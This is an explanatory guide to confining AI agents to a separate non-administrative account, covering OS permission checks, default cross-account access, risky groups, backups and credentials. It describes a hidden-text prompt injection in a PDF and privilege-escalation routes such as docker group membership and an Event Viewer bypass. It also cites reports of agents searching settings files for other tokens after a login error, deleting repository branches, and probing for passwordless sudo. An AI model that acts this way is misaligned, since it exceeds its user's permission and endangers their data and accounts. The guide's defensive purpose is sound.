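# Running an AI agent in a separate, non-administrative user account

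## What problem is a separate account meant to solve?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as running commands or editing files. People use agents for jobs that take many small steps, such as writing and testing software, sorting documents and filling in web forms. An agent normally runs under the account of whoever started it. Windows, macOS and Linux use the account to decide what a program may access, so an agent can normally read, change and delete whatever its user can.

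Running the agent in a separate, non-administrative account is an easy way to narrow that reach. The user creates a second account without administrator rights on the same computer (the agent account) and gives it access to the one folder that holds the work (the project folder). The user's own files and logins stay in their everyday account (the main account). An administrator account can change the whole system and other accounts' files, and an account without those rights is called a standard account. Linux and macOS also have an all-powerful account, root, whose rights an administrator can temporarily use.

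A separate account is one kind of sandbox, which is any enforced limit on what a program can reach. Containers and virtual machines are heavier kinds. A container is an isolated environment for programs that usually shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, the reason to use a sandbox is that the user can then rely on enforced limits and not just on the agent's intentions.

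### How a command gets its rights

The AI model cannot touch a file by itself. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, explain that a model using a tool only proposes the call, and that some other program has to execute it. That surrounding program often goes by the name of harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex:

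1. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run something, for example `ls`, which lists the files in a folder.
3. The harness runs the command on the user's machine and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a command.

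The account matters at step 3. Running a command starts a process, which is a running program that acts with the identity of the account that started it. If the harness runs under the account of a user called Maria, so do the command and any further programs it starts. When one of these processes tries to access a file, the operating system compares the process's identity with the file's access control list, which specifies which accounts and groups may read, change or run the file. Because the list identifies only accounts and groups, it can't distinguish a command Maria typed herself from one the agent ran under her account.

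Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, states the consequence flatly: an agent with a real user's permissions "can do everything the user can do". (Codex's default mode then narrows this with a sandbox of its own, which confines writing to the working folder and blocks the internet unless the user allows it. Not every agent does this.)

Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answering one message, so reading each command before it runs is a poor way to manage the risk. According to Wiesen, before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users there had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or switch on a mode with no approvals and no restrictions. Users can avoid that choice if the operating system enforces a limit, because commands inside the limit can run without a person watching.

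### What an ordinary main account exposes

Code of Honor's *sandvault*, an open-source tool that runs agents in a separate macOS account, comes with a list of what an agent in the main account can get at: files, credentials, browser login cookies, and other computers by way of SSH keys. The list is part of a sales pitch, but anyone can check it against their own home folder. A fuller version for a typical home or office computer looks like this:

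- Documents, photos and any mail on the disk.
- Browser logins. After someone signs in to a website, the browser keeps a cookie, a small piece of data that proves to the site that this browser has already signed in. A thief with a copy of the cookie may get into the account without the password.
- Access keys. SSH keys are files that let their holder into other computers, and many online services issue similar tokens. Both often sit in the home folder as ordinary files.
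- Synchronised cloud folders. A program sees these as normal folders. If a command deletes or overwrites something in one, the synchronising software will usually repeat the change in the cloud and on the person's other devices.
- Attached drives, including network drives and the external disk with the backups, if it happens to be plugged in.

Cookies, keys, tokens and passwords are credentials, meaning anything that proves identity to a service. An attacker who obtains one can do harm beyond the computer, in any service it gives access to.

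Some of this has additional protection. macOS, for instance, asks the user for permission before a program first reads the Documents folder. But a person who once clicked "Allow" for their terminal has generally also given that permission to commands run there, including the agent's.

### Three causes of harm

An agent can cause damage by mistake, without any attacker. Suppose Maria asks the agent to clear duplicate photos off a full disk, and it deletes the originals because the model misjudges which folder holds the copies. Microsoft (2025), introducing an experimental Windows feature for agents, warns that AI models occasionally hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs. OpenAI cautions that Codex in its full access mode can reach beyond the project directory and might do unintentional damage.

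A prompt injection is text that someone puts in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. For example, Maria might ask the agent to summarize a PDF from a stranger that contains an instruction, in tiny white type, to find her tax returns and upload them to a website. This can work because the loop described above puts whatever a command reads into the same prompt as Maria's request, and nothing guarantees that the model will keep the two apart. Microsoft lists data theft and malware installation as possible results.

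Malicious code is the remaining cause. Maria wants some old videos in a newer format, so the agent finds and installs a free converter. The converter works, but it also copies her browser logins and sends them off. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), about an agent program that people host on their own machines, lists this danger next to the previous one: OpenClaw can take in untrusted text, can download and execute "skills" (add-ons that contain code) from outside sources, and acts with whatever credentials its owner assigned to it.

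These problems are worth separating because they have different remedies. A better model makes fewer mistakes and may recognise an injected instruction. It might also decline to install a suspicious converter, but once the converter is running, the quality of the model no longer matters. The converter is an ordinary process with the account's rights, and its author may have built it to attempt privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than the account was given, usually through a software flaw or a bad setting.

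A merely mistaken agent is less dangerous in this respect but can still do harm. When the operating system refuses a command, the error message goes back into the prompt like any other output, and the model may generate a different command to reach the same file.

These causes can also overlap. Injected text can include instructions to install malware. Microsoft lists tampering with the agent's stored memory as a risk, and such tampering could preserve a bad instruction after the document that carried it is gone. An account boundary works the same way whatever the cause, because the operating system decides whether a process can open a file based on the account the process runs under.

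### "Not an administrator" and "a different account"

Running an AI agent in a separate account protects the files of the person who uses the agent. People often confuse this with running the agent without administrator rights, which protects the system and other people's accounts.

Suppose Maria's everyday account is a standard account and the agent runs in it. Commands that try to overwrite a file in the Windows folder or open documents in her brother's account on the same computer will fail. The command that deletes her thesis will still succeed, because Maria is allowed to delete it. The malicious video converter can also do nearly as much harm as it could in an administrator account, since it needs no special rights to read her browser cookies, encrypt her photos for ransom, or add itself to the programs that start when she signs in.

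Wiesen notes that, by default, Windows users cannot read one another's profile folders, which hold their documents and settings. If the agent runs in its own account, Windows therefore refuses a command that tries to read Maria's thesis, just as it refused access to her brother's documents. This protection is weak if the agent's account has administrator rights, because an administrator can rewrite the access control list on Maria's folders and then open them.

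| Where the agent runs | The system and other people's accounts | The user's own files and logins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main account, administrator | Within reach once a command obtains administrator rights | Within reach |
| Main account, standard | Out of reach | Within reach |
| Separate account, administrator | Within reach once a command obtains administrator rights | Within reach once a command obtains administrator rights |
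| Separate account, standard | Out of reach | Out of reach, except what the user shares |

"Out of reach" here assumes sensible file permissions and no successful privilege escalation. Programs that an administrator starts usually do not get full administrator rights until the person approves a prompt with a click or a password. The prompt is a real safeguard when it appears unexpectedly, but a weaker one when it appears halfway through a job that the person wants finished.

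Microsoft plans to address this problem on Windows by giving each agent an account separate from the user's and barring agents from holding more rights than the user who started them. The limit explicitly includes administrative rights.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of limiting a program's privileges predates AI. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, least privilege, says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse.

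The paper also describes an arrangement very close to a separate agent account. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permissions, and they point out that one person may need two. To prevent accidents, someone with access to valuable information can sign in as a different principal, one without that access, when using the computer for an unrelated purpose.

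On personal computers, the part of the advice about administrator accounts was adopted first. Microsoft's *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to User Accounts on Windows XP* presented the "least-privileged user account" as an important part of the defence against malicious software. That approach leaves the gap shown in the second row of the table, which a group at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories set out to close. In *Polaris*, Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) observed that Solitaire does not need to search a hard drive for secrets, yet Windows let it. They argued that protecting system files did little about this, since identity thieves and ransomware both target the user's data.

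Polaris was a package for Windows XP that started ordinary applications in restricted accounts. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file into a folder that the restricted account could open, launched Excel under that account, and kept the copy and the original synchronized. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that one file and little else. About 25 people inside Hewlett-Packard, and some outside it, used the first test version. Several ran into viruses, and the damage they reported stayed inside the restricted account. This result is encouraging, but the pilot was small, relied on users' own reports, and had no comparison group. The developers also acknowledged that the test version did not limit network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor.

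Polaris inferred what an application needed from what the user clicked on, so opening a file also gave the application access to it. This approach does not carry over well to agents, which pick their own files and often their own programs. Wiesen ran into the same difficulty with AppContainer, the sandbox built into Windows, which suits applications whose exact needs are known in advance. A coding agent runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else it chooses as it works. "The least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" is hard to specify when nobody yet knows what the job will involve. Limiting the agent to a project folder is a workable approximation, but the folder will sometimes be too narrow or too wide.

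The largest deployment of the idea is on phones. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives every app its own user ID, the number Linux uses to tell accounts apart, and runs each app in its own process. The kernel then keeps apps out of each other's data with the same mechanism that kept users apart on shared Unix computers. Separate identities for separate programs can therefore work on a very large scale without users noticing them.

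Google later added protections beyond separate user IDs. Android 5.0 introduced access rules that apps cannot override, at first only between apps and the system. Android 8.0 restricted which requests an app may make to the kernel, and Android 9 extended the access rules to each app individually. Google considers the most significant effect of the Android 9 change to be that apps could no longer make their own data readable to every other app on the phone, which separate user IDs had never prevented.

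## How does the operating system keep accounts apart?

The user IDs that separate Android's apps come from Unix, the family of operating systems that Linux and macOS follow. On both, every process has the user ID of the account it runs under and the IDs of the groups that account belongs to. A group is a named set of accounts, such as everyone working on one project. Every file and folder has an owner, a group and a short set of permissions. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's IDs with the file's owner and group and checks the permissions, then either opens the file or returns an error.

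### A file request on Linux and macOS

Suppose an agent runs `cat /srv/project/notes.txt`, a command that prints the contents of a file. The kernel works along the path from left to right, in the order given in the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*:

1. It starts at the top folder, `/`, and checks whether the process has search permission there, meaning permission to pass through the folder to something inside it.
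2. It finds `srv`, checks search permission on that, and does the same for `project`. If any folder along the way fails the check, the command ends with "Permission denied" and the kernel goes no further.
3. At `notes.txt` it checks the permission that the command needs, in this case permission to read.

For each check the kernel picks one of three sets of permissions. If the process's account owns the file or folder, the owner's set applies. If it doesn't, but one of the process's groups is the file's group, the group's set applies. Everyone else gets the remaining set, usually called "others". The kernel never combines sets, so an owner can, oddly, lack access to a file that everybody else may read. (The owner can put this right, because owners may always change the permissions on their own files.)

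Each set holds up to three permissions, which mean different things for files and folders:

| Permission | On a file | On a folder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read (4) | Read the contents | List the names inside |
| Write (2) | Change the contents | With execute permission, create, rename and delete things inside |
| Execute (1) | Run it as a program | Pass through to what is inside |

Read counts as 4, write as 2 and execute as 1, and the permissions in a set are added to give one digit. So 7 means all three permissions, 5 means read and execute, and 0 means none. A full permission number has one digit each for the owner, the group and others. If a folder is marked 750, its owner has full access, its group can look but not make changes, and others have no access.

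An agent can't use a symbolic link (a small file that points to another path) to get into a closed folder. It may create a link in its own folder that points to Maria's thesis, but when it opens the link, the kernel checks permissions along the real path, just as it would without the link.

Root skips almost all of these permission checks. The one exception in the manual is that root cannot run a file as a program if nobody has execute permission on it.

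### The same check with real numbers

On an example computer running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, the agent runs under an account called `agent`, which belongs to its own group and to a group called `project`. Maria is also in `project`. The folders `/`, `/home` and `/srv` have 755 permissions, so any account can pass through them.

The agent tries to read `/home/maria/.ssh/id_ed25519`, one of Maria's SSH keys. The key's permissions are 600 and her home folder's are 750. At `/home/maria`, the kernel finds that the agent is neither the owner nor a member of the folder's group, which on Ubuntu is normally a private group with Maria as its only member. The last digit of 750 therefore applies. It is 0, so the request fails before the kernel checks the key's own permissions. If the home folder were open to other accounts, the key's 600 would still keep the agent out, but the agent could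 read a letter marked 644 in the same folder.

**A file in a public folder.** The file `/srv/public/manual.txt` has mode 644, and its folder has mode 755. The agent again falls under "others", so the file's last digit, 4, lets it read the file but not change it, which would require write permission (2). Deleting the file requires write permission on the folder, and the folder's last digit, 5, doesn't include that. The agent can still make a copy somewhere else and edit the copy.

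Maria owns `/srv/project`, which belongs to the group `project` and has the permission number 2770. The agent is in the group, so the second 7 applies, and the agent can list the folder and create and delete files in it. Maria's brother's account isn't in the group, so the 0 applies and it can't see what is inside. Whether the agent can read or change a file depends on that file's own number. If `notes.txt` belongs to the group `project` and is set to 660, the agent can read and change it. If it is set to 644, the agent can read it but not change it. If Maria has set it to 600, the agent can do neither, but it can still delete the file because deletion depends on the folder's number.

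The leading 2 in 2770 gives new files in the folder the group `project`. Without it, Linux would give them the main group of whoever created them, while macOS would still use the folder's group. The 2 doesn't affect the new files' read, write and execute permissions. Many programs create files as 644, so Maria may be able to read the agent's work but not edit it in place.

Three sets of permissions are too coarse for some purposes, so Linux and macOS also accept extra entries for individual accounts. Ubuntu's developers needed these entries when they closed home folders to other accounts. Some virtual machine software runs under its own account, so it could no longer open disk images that people kept in their home folders. Murray (2021), in *Private home directories for Ubuntu 21.04*, solves this with an entry that gives that account access and keeps the folder closed to everyone else.

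### Identifiers, tokens and lists on Windows

Windows uses lists of such entries for all its file permissions. It identifies accounts and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), long numbers issued when someone creates an account or group, instead of small account numbers. According to Microsoft's *Security identifiers*, Windows never issues the same SID twice. So if Maria deletes the agent account and later creates another with the same name, the new account starts without the old one's access. Linux, by contrast, may give a deleted account's number to a new account, which then owns any files the old one left behind.

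When an account signs in, Windows creates an access token. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, the token contains the account's security identifier (SID), the SIDs of its groups, a SID for the login session, and a list of the account's privileges (powers over the system as a whole). Every process that runs for the account has a copy of the token and passes a copy to any process it starts.

Each entry in a file's access control list allows or denies certain rights to one account or group. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* explains that Windows reads the entries in order and compares each with the SIDs in the token. Windows denies access as soon as a matching entry denies any right the process requested, and grants access as soon as matching entries have allowed all the requested rights. If it reaches the end of the list and some requested rights haven't been allowed, it denies access.

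Suppose the agent tries to read `C:\Users\Maria\Documents\thesis.docx`. The file's access list normally allows Maria, the Administrators group, and SYSTEM, the identity Windows itself runs under. A standard agent account's token contains none of these, so Windows finds no matching entry and denies access. An agent running with full administrator rights would match the Administrators entry and could read the file.

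Unlike Linux, Windows adds up an account's rights, so an account can get read access through one group and write access through another. The order of the entries in a file's access control list also matters, because an entry that denies access has no effect if Windows has already found enough entries that allow it. A file with no list is open to everyone, but Microsoft's *DACLs and ACEs* notes that an empty list denies access to everyone.

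A bigger practical difference is that Linux and macOS check permissions on every folder along the path, while Windows by default checks only the file or folder that the process asks for. Microsoft documents the setting that controls this behaviour in *Bypass traverse checking*. Mark Russinovich demonstrated the effect in a 2005 Microsoft post, *The Bypass Traverse Checking (or is it the Change Notify?) Privilege*. He used Notepad to open a log file inside a system folder, although he had no permission to open the folder itself. He points out that this is usually harmless, because files normally inherit the permissions of the folder they are in.

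On Windows, Maria can share one folder deep inside her Documents with the agent without giving it access to any of the folders above, whereas on Linux she would have to give the agent search permission on every folder leading to it. But if she later blocks the agent's access to Documents on Windows, it may still have access to a subfolder that she once shared separately.

### What Microsoft promises about the boundary between users

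Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide whether a reported weakness in Windows gets a security update, and last revised them in May 2026. The criteria list several "security boundaries", which are separations that Windows is supposed to uphold against hostile code. One is the boundary between users, under which no user should be able to access or tamper with another's code and data without authorisation.

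| Separation | Does Microsoft intend to repair breaches with security updates? |
| --- | --- |
| One user from another | Yes |
| One login session from another | Yes |
| A process from other processes it has no authority over | Yes |
| A non-administrative process from the kernel | Yes |
| An administrator from the kernel | No, Microsoft does not count this as a boundary |
| User Account Control, the prompt before a program gets administrator rights | Not by default |

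The "yes" is a statement of intent, not a guarantee. A weakness must violate a boundary, be severe enough, and affect a version of Windows that Microsoft still supports, and even then Microsoft offers repairs only "where commercially reasonable". It also reserves the right to decide otherwise at any time. Still, if someone found a way for a standard agent account to read Maria's private documents, Microsoft would treat it as a defect in Windows and most likely repair it in a monthly update. Microsoft makes no such commitment to someone who runs the agent in an administrator account and relies on the prompt.

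The prompt's weakness also shows why two accounts keep programs apart better than two levels of rights in one account do. Since Windows Vista, an administrator has had two tokens, an ordinary one for daily use and a full one for approved tasks. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), on Microsoft's security blog, explains that both tokens shared one profile and that many ways around the prompt exploited this. One of them used Event Viewer, a Windows tool that ran with full rights without asking. The tool looked for a program it needed first in the user's personal settings, where any ordinary process could write. An attacker could put a different program there, and Windows would run it with administrator rights and no prompt. A separate standard account has its own profile, so a process in it has no access to the settings that Maria's programs rely on.

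### Processes, saved passwords and the screen

The operating system also keeps each account's running programs separate. An account without administrator rights can't stop another account's programs or read their memory, such as the cookies a browser is using. It can usually see that those programs are running, and on many Linux systems it can also see the full command that started each one. If Maria types a password as part of a command, the agent account may be able to read it while the command runs.

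Windows, macOS and the common Linux desktops keep an encrypted store of saved passwords for each account, which normally unlocks when that account signs in. The agent account's store starts out empty. A browser run from the agent account also starts with a fresh profile, so it isn't signed in to Maria's bank or mail sites.

The screen, the clipboard and the keyboard belong to a login session, which begins when someone signs in and ends when they sign out. Two people can be signed in to one computer at once, each with their own desktop and open windows, and programs in one session can't normally see or operate the other. ADMIN Magazine's *Security boundaries in Windows* adds that programs in one session also can't reach network drives connected in another.

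A separate account does not always come with a separate session. Windows lets Maria start a single program as a different user from her own desktop. Windows then checks the program's file requests against the other account, but the program's window opens among hers, and it can generally take pictures of her screen and read her clipboard, including any password she copies from her password manager. X11, the older display system on Linux, is even less restrictive, because any program that can draw on the screen can also record keystrokes meant for other windows. Its successor, Wayland, prevents most of this.

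This matters most for agents that operate the desktop by taking screenshots, moving the mouse pointer and typing. If such an agent works in Maria's session, the file permissions described above hardly restrain it. It could open her thesis from the File menu of her open word processor. The word processor runs under Maria's account, so the operating system treats the request as hers and grants it. The agent could also send mail from her mail program, use a website where she is already logged in, and see any messages that pop up while it works.

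A desktop agent therefore needs its own session as well as its own account. Microsoft's experimental agent feature gives the agent both. Its Windows session has its own desktop and runs in parallel with the user's. The agent has only a limited view of what the user is doing, and it can start any application installed for all users. An agent that only runs commands doesn't need a screen, but a malicious program it installs might use one, so the agent is safer outside Maria's session too.

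### Privacy permissions on macOS

macOS has an additional layer of checks that depend on which program is asking as well as on the account. The request for consent to read the Documents folder is one of them. Others cover the Desktop and Downloads folders, contacts, photos, recording the screen and controlling other programs.

These checks add to the file permissions and can't override them. Even if Maria has given her terminal app access to the whole disk, a terminal in the agent account can't open her private folders, because the file permissions block it first. Consent to read contacts or the Documents folder generally applies to one account, so the agent account starts without any.

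Some of the broadest permissions, such as access to the whole disk, screen recording, and control of the mouse and keyboard, generally apply to a program in every account on the Mac, and normally only an administrator can grant them. If Maria once allowed her terminal to record the screen, the agent's terminal can probably do so too, though in its own session it would capture only the agent's desktop.

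### What stays open by default

By default, all three systems leave some things accessible across accounts. This access is by design, so security updates will not remove it.

On Ubuntu, the agent's access to Maria's files depends mainly on how old her account is. Before version 21.04 (2021), Ubuntu let every account list and read other people's home folders. Murray explains that this suited families who shared a computer and universities where people worked together. Home folders are now private by default, but only on new installations and for accounts created after an upgrade. If Maria set up her account in 2019 and has only upgraded since, her home folder may still have the old permissions (755), which would let the agent read any file in it that isn't separately protected. The Ubuntu forum thread *Private home directories for Ubuntu 21.04 onwards?* justified the change with a similar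 case, in which an attacker who takes over a less privileged worker account can read the administrator's data.

macOS is more open than current Ubuntu. By default it lets every account into the top level of every other home folder and protects only the standard folders inside, such as Documents. This is how the US Defense Information Systems Agency's security guide for macOS 26 describes it, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must secure users' home folders* (2026). Part of the reason is a group called `staff`. A Mac home folder normally belongs to this group, and ordinary local accounts are all members of it. A home folder marked 750, which kept the agent out in the Ubuntu example, would let it in on a Mac, because the agent would fall under the middle digit instead of the last.

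Maria's SSH key would still be safe there, since the key and its folder normally have stricter permissions. But according to Tenable's *5.1.1 Ensure Home Folders Are Secure*, which covers macOS 14, other users can look inside any new folder she creates, whereas they can see that she has a Documents folder but not what is in it. If she keeps her thesis in a folder called Thesis next to Documents, the agent can probably read it.

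The check in the defence guide, which Stigaview's *The macOS system must secure users' home folders* reproduces, accepts only permission modes 700 and 711 for a home folder. Mode 700 shuts the agent out completely, while 711 stops it from listing the folder but still lets it pass through, so it could open the thesis if it knew or guessed the path.

On Windows, home folders are private, and most of the risk is elsewhere on the drive. *Permissions for system files and directories must conform to minimum requirements* (STIG Viewer, 2026), part of the agency's guide for Windows 11, lists the default permissions on `C:\`. The Authenticated Users group can create folders there, and can modify or delete the files and subfolders that inherit these permissions. If Maria creates a folder `C:\Thesis`, it inherits them, so the agent can read, change or delete everything in it. The Windows and Program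 Files folders have stricter permissions, which let ordinary users read and run their contents but not change them.

Authenticated Users sounds like a select group, but in practice it means everyone with an account on the computer, as Kansas State University's *Windows 10 File Permissions* warns students. Windows puts accounts in it automatically when they sign in, so Maria can't keep the agent out by removing it from a group. Microsoft's own agent accounts have the same access to folders that are open to all authenticated users. (OpenAI's sandbox for Windows adds a further check on writing.)

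Each system also has folders that are deliberately shared between accounts. Windows has `C:\Users\Public`, macOS has `/Users/Shared`, and Linux and macOS both have `/tmp`, where programs put temporary files. Any account can create files in `/tmp` and can often read other accounts' files there, but it can't delete them. If Maria's mail program unpacks a document there, the agent may be able to read it until something removes it.

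Many USB sticks and portable disks use exFAT, a format that does not record owners or permissions. On Windows, any account can normally read and write such a disk while it is plugged in. macOS and Linux assign their own permissions to it, and on a Mac these usually give every account access.

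## What should the agent account be denied, and what does it need?

A new standard account starts with almost none of the access that an agent could misuse. People add access later, usually because a command failed and a broad permission was the quickest fix. Most of the job is therefore refusing broad permissions and finding narrower ones. *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for companies from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, states the principle of least privilege for agents as "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task".

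The alternative is to grant broad access and check each action, but Anthropic's experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, counts against this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic built an automated reviewer to take over approvals, and it let through 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In one such incident, the agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched settings files for other tokens that might work.

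Sometimes a reviewer would see nothing wrong. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled test at Anthropic in which a phishing attack led an employee to tell Claude Code to fetch keys for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. Claude did it in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking whether the user wanted this would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. The agent could not have sent the keys if its account had been unable to read them.

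| Access | Harm it permits | Narrower substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator membership or passwordless `sudo` | Changing any file, program or account | Maria installs what the agent needs |
| Groups that amount to administrator rights | The same, by a detour | A version of the tool that runs without root, or a virtual machine |
| Main home folder | Reading, changing or deleting her files | Copies of the files the task needs |
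| Cloud-synchronised folders | Deletions that spread to her other devices | Copies in the project folder |
| Attached and network drives | Loss or theft of whatever is on them | Unplugging the drive, or a read-only login to one shared folder |
| Backups | Loss of the means of repair, and theft of old copies | Backups that run from another account |
| SSH keys | Entry to other computers | A new key that opens one server or repository |
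| Cloud tokens | Deleting or leaking online data, running up bills | A token with few permissions and an early expiry date |
| Main browser profile | Acting as Maria on every site where she is logged in | An empty profile |
| Password manager | Entry to nearly everything she uses | One password, for one unimportant login |
| Payment details | Purchases and fraud | Maria pays, or a prepaid card with little on it |
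| Apple, Google or Microsoft login | Access to mail, files, saved passwords and devices | No login, or a new one with nothing in it |
| Camera and microphone | Recording the room | Recordings that Maria makes herself |
| Screen recording and control of other programs | Seeing her work and acting through her programs | A separate login session |

### Administrator rights under other names

On Linux and macOS, putting `sudo` in front of a command runs it as root if the account has permission. Normally the user has to type a password first. With passwordless sudo they don't, so an agent in such an account can do anything root can.

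According to Ubuntu's *Configure your board for headless use*, the first account has passwordless sudo by default on the pre-installed images that people use on rented cloud servers and small single-board computers. Raspberry Pi OS had the same default until version 6.2, in April 2026, and Raspberry Pi did not change the setting on existing installations. On such a machine, the agent needs a new account even if nobody else uses the computer.

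An agent may well find this access if it exists. In July 2026, joshtronic's *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* described moving Claude Code and other agents into their own account, with mostly read-only access to anything else. He had watched the agent try to find out "on numerous occasions" whether it had passwordless sudo. This is one user's observation, without a count or a log. The checks may also be innocent, since an agent may be about to follow installation instructions from the web, which often begin with `sudo`.

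Membership of certain groups is easier to overlook. The best-known case on Linux is `docker`, the group for people who use Docker, a popular program for running containers. Docker's documentation warns that the group "grants root-level privileges". No software flaw is involved:

1. The `docker` command has no special rights. It passes requests to a background service, which normally runs as root.
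2. Anyone in the `docker` group may send requests to that service.
3. A request can ask for a container in which the computer's whole disk appears as a folder, `/host`. As Docker explains, the container can then change the disk without any restriction.
4. A command inside the container opens `/host/home/maria`. It runs as root, so the permissions on Maria's home folder don't stop it.

An agent that needs containers can use Docker's rootless mode, which runs the service without root privileges, or run Docker inside a virtual machine. Docker also describes a setup where the user enters a group password to get access to Docker in one terminal window, but warns against relying on it to contain untrusted code. Malicious code in the account could alter the account's startup files or scripts and wait for the user to enter the password.

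Other Linux groups to avoid:

- `lxd` and `libvirt` control other services for containers and virtual machines. Canonical's *Setting up a secure shared development environment with LXD*, from the company behind Ubuntu, says that LXD's users indirectly have full root access and that Docker and Libvirt share the problem. The first account on Ubuntu's pre-installed images is in `lxd`, so turning off passwordless sudo there is not enough.
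- `disk` gives direct access to the drives, underneath the file system and its permissions. The Debian Wiki calls it "mostly equivalent to root access".
- `shadow` lets its members read the file of password hashes. These are scrambled versions of every account's password, and an attacker can test guesses against them at leisure.
- `staff`, on Debian, lets its members put programs in a folder that the system searches before the standard ones. The agent could leave a program there under the name of an everyday command, and Maria would run it the next time she typed that command. (This is different from the `staff` group on a Mac.)

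After you remove the agent account from a group, programs it is already running keep the old membership until they exit, so the account has to sign out completely.

On Windows, membership in Backup Operators, like membership in Administrators, could give the agent too much access. According to a US defence rule for Windows 11, members of Backup Operators can read and write any file, whatever its permissions (STIG Viewer, 2026). Microsoft's *Back up files and directories* adds that the right to back up files works only for programs that use the Windows backup interface. An ordinary command to open Maria's thesis would therefore still fail, but a backup program that the agent started could copy it.

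### Why the agent must not reach the backups

File permissions can't protect the project folder from the agent, because the agent has to change files there. If it deletes the wrong ones, Maria will need a backup that the agent couldn't also damage.

Suppose she asks the agent to free up some space while her backup disk, which is open to every account, is plugged in. The agent finds thousands of files on the disk that duplicate ones on the computer, and it deletes these backup copies. Ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) often looks for backups on purpose, because a victim who has one doesn't need to pay.

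The agent shouldn't be able to read the backups either. A backup of Maria's home folder contains her thesis and probably her SSH keys, and the copies may not have the permissions that protect the originals.

The backup should therefore run from Maria's main account or as a system service, reading the project folder and writing to a place the agent can't open. If the agent saved its own work to the backup disk, it would need permission to write there. The defence rule on Backup Operators similarly requires members of that group to have separate accounts for backup duties.

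Backups also copy any damage the agent does. If the agent empties a file on Monday and Maria notices on Thursday, a nightly backup that keeps only the latest version will contain only the empty file. She needs a backup that keeps older versions for at least as long as she might take to notice. Many cloud services keep deleted files for a few weeks, but an agent that can log in to the service could delete those too.

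Programmers sometimes use Git, a program that records every version of a project, to undo an agent's mistakes. This works well for small mistakes, but Git keeps its record in a hidden folder inside the project folder, where the agent can delete it. An online copy is safer, though an agent with permission to update it can usually damage it too. Claude Code's automated reviewer has rules against actions that cause irreversible loss. Anthropic's examples include mass deletion of cloud storage and "force-pushing", which replaces the online history with the local one. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from an online repository.

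### Logins, devices and data that follow the person

Maria's Apple, Google or Microsoft login is probably the most damaging thing she could enter in the agent account. She might do it without much thought, because a new account often asks for one during setup. If she signs in to iCloud and it synchronises her Documents folder, macOS can download her documents into the agent's home folder. The permissions on her main account would still protect the originals, but the agent could read the copies. Signing in to a browser and turning on synchronisation can also copy her saved passwords into the agent account.

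The login usually gives access to her mail as well. Most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email, so a program that can read the mail can get into many accounts whose passwords it never had.

Leanpub's *Running on macOS Using a Non Privileged Account*, a short book chapter, describes how its author tries out agents in a Mac account with no administrator rights and no access to his iCloud account, to keep financial and medical documents out of reach. He calls this "partial security" and recommends containers to readers who want more.

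The agent may not need any other credentials, since Maria can often do the single step that requires a login and leave the rest to the agent. If the agent does need to log in somewhere, a new login created for it is better than a copy of hers, because she can cancel it without disrupting anything else. She shouldn't paste her own password into the conversation, because everything there goes to the company that runs the model, and many agents also keep a record of the conversation in their home folder.

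An agent that tests web pages needs a browser, but it doesn't need access to Maria's. Code of Honor's sandvault, for example, gives its agents a Chrome browser that runs without a visible window and can't access the user's profile or cookies.

Few tasks require a camera or microphone. On Debian, the groups `video` and `audio` give access to them, so the agent account should be in neither. Many Linux desktops also give access to whoever is signed in at the screen, but an agent that runs in the background doesn't get access this way. On a Mac, Maria can refuse when a program in the agent account asks to use the camera or microphone, but she should also check the permissions for screen recording and control of other programs, which apply to the whole Mac.

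### What the account needs

The agent account needs a login for the model, a project folder and sometimes a token for an online service. It can also run the programs that an administrator has installed for everyone. Like any account, it has a home folder for settings and temporary files. It needs internet access to reach the model, but an ordinary computer doesn't limit where else it can connect, so separate network rules are needed.

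The model login should belong to the agent alone and have a spending limit set with the model provider. The harness has to read this credential to work, so file permissions normally can't keep other programs in the agent account from reading it too. If the malicious video converter steals it, someone else can use the model at Maria's expense, but the limit caps the loss. Other stolen credentials can also cost money. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* mentions a permission that lets a program use the site's AI assistant in the owner's name, with extra charges once the monthly allowance runs out.

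The project folder should contain what the task requires and no secrets. Software projects often include a settings file with passwords in it, which the agent will be able to read. Reference material that the agent only has to consult can be read-only.

On GitHub, where many people store code and websites, a token can be limited to particular projects, which GitHub calls repositories. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. A "classic" token gives access to all of its owner's repositories and those of any organisations they can access. With a fine-grained token, the owner chooses the repositories, what the holder may do in them, and when the token expires. GitHub also allows tokens that never expire, but an agent's token should expire when the job is due to end, since a stolen token works until it expires or the owner cancels it.

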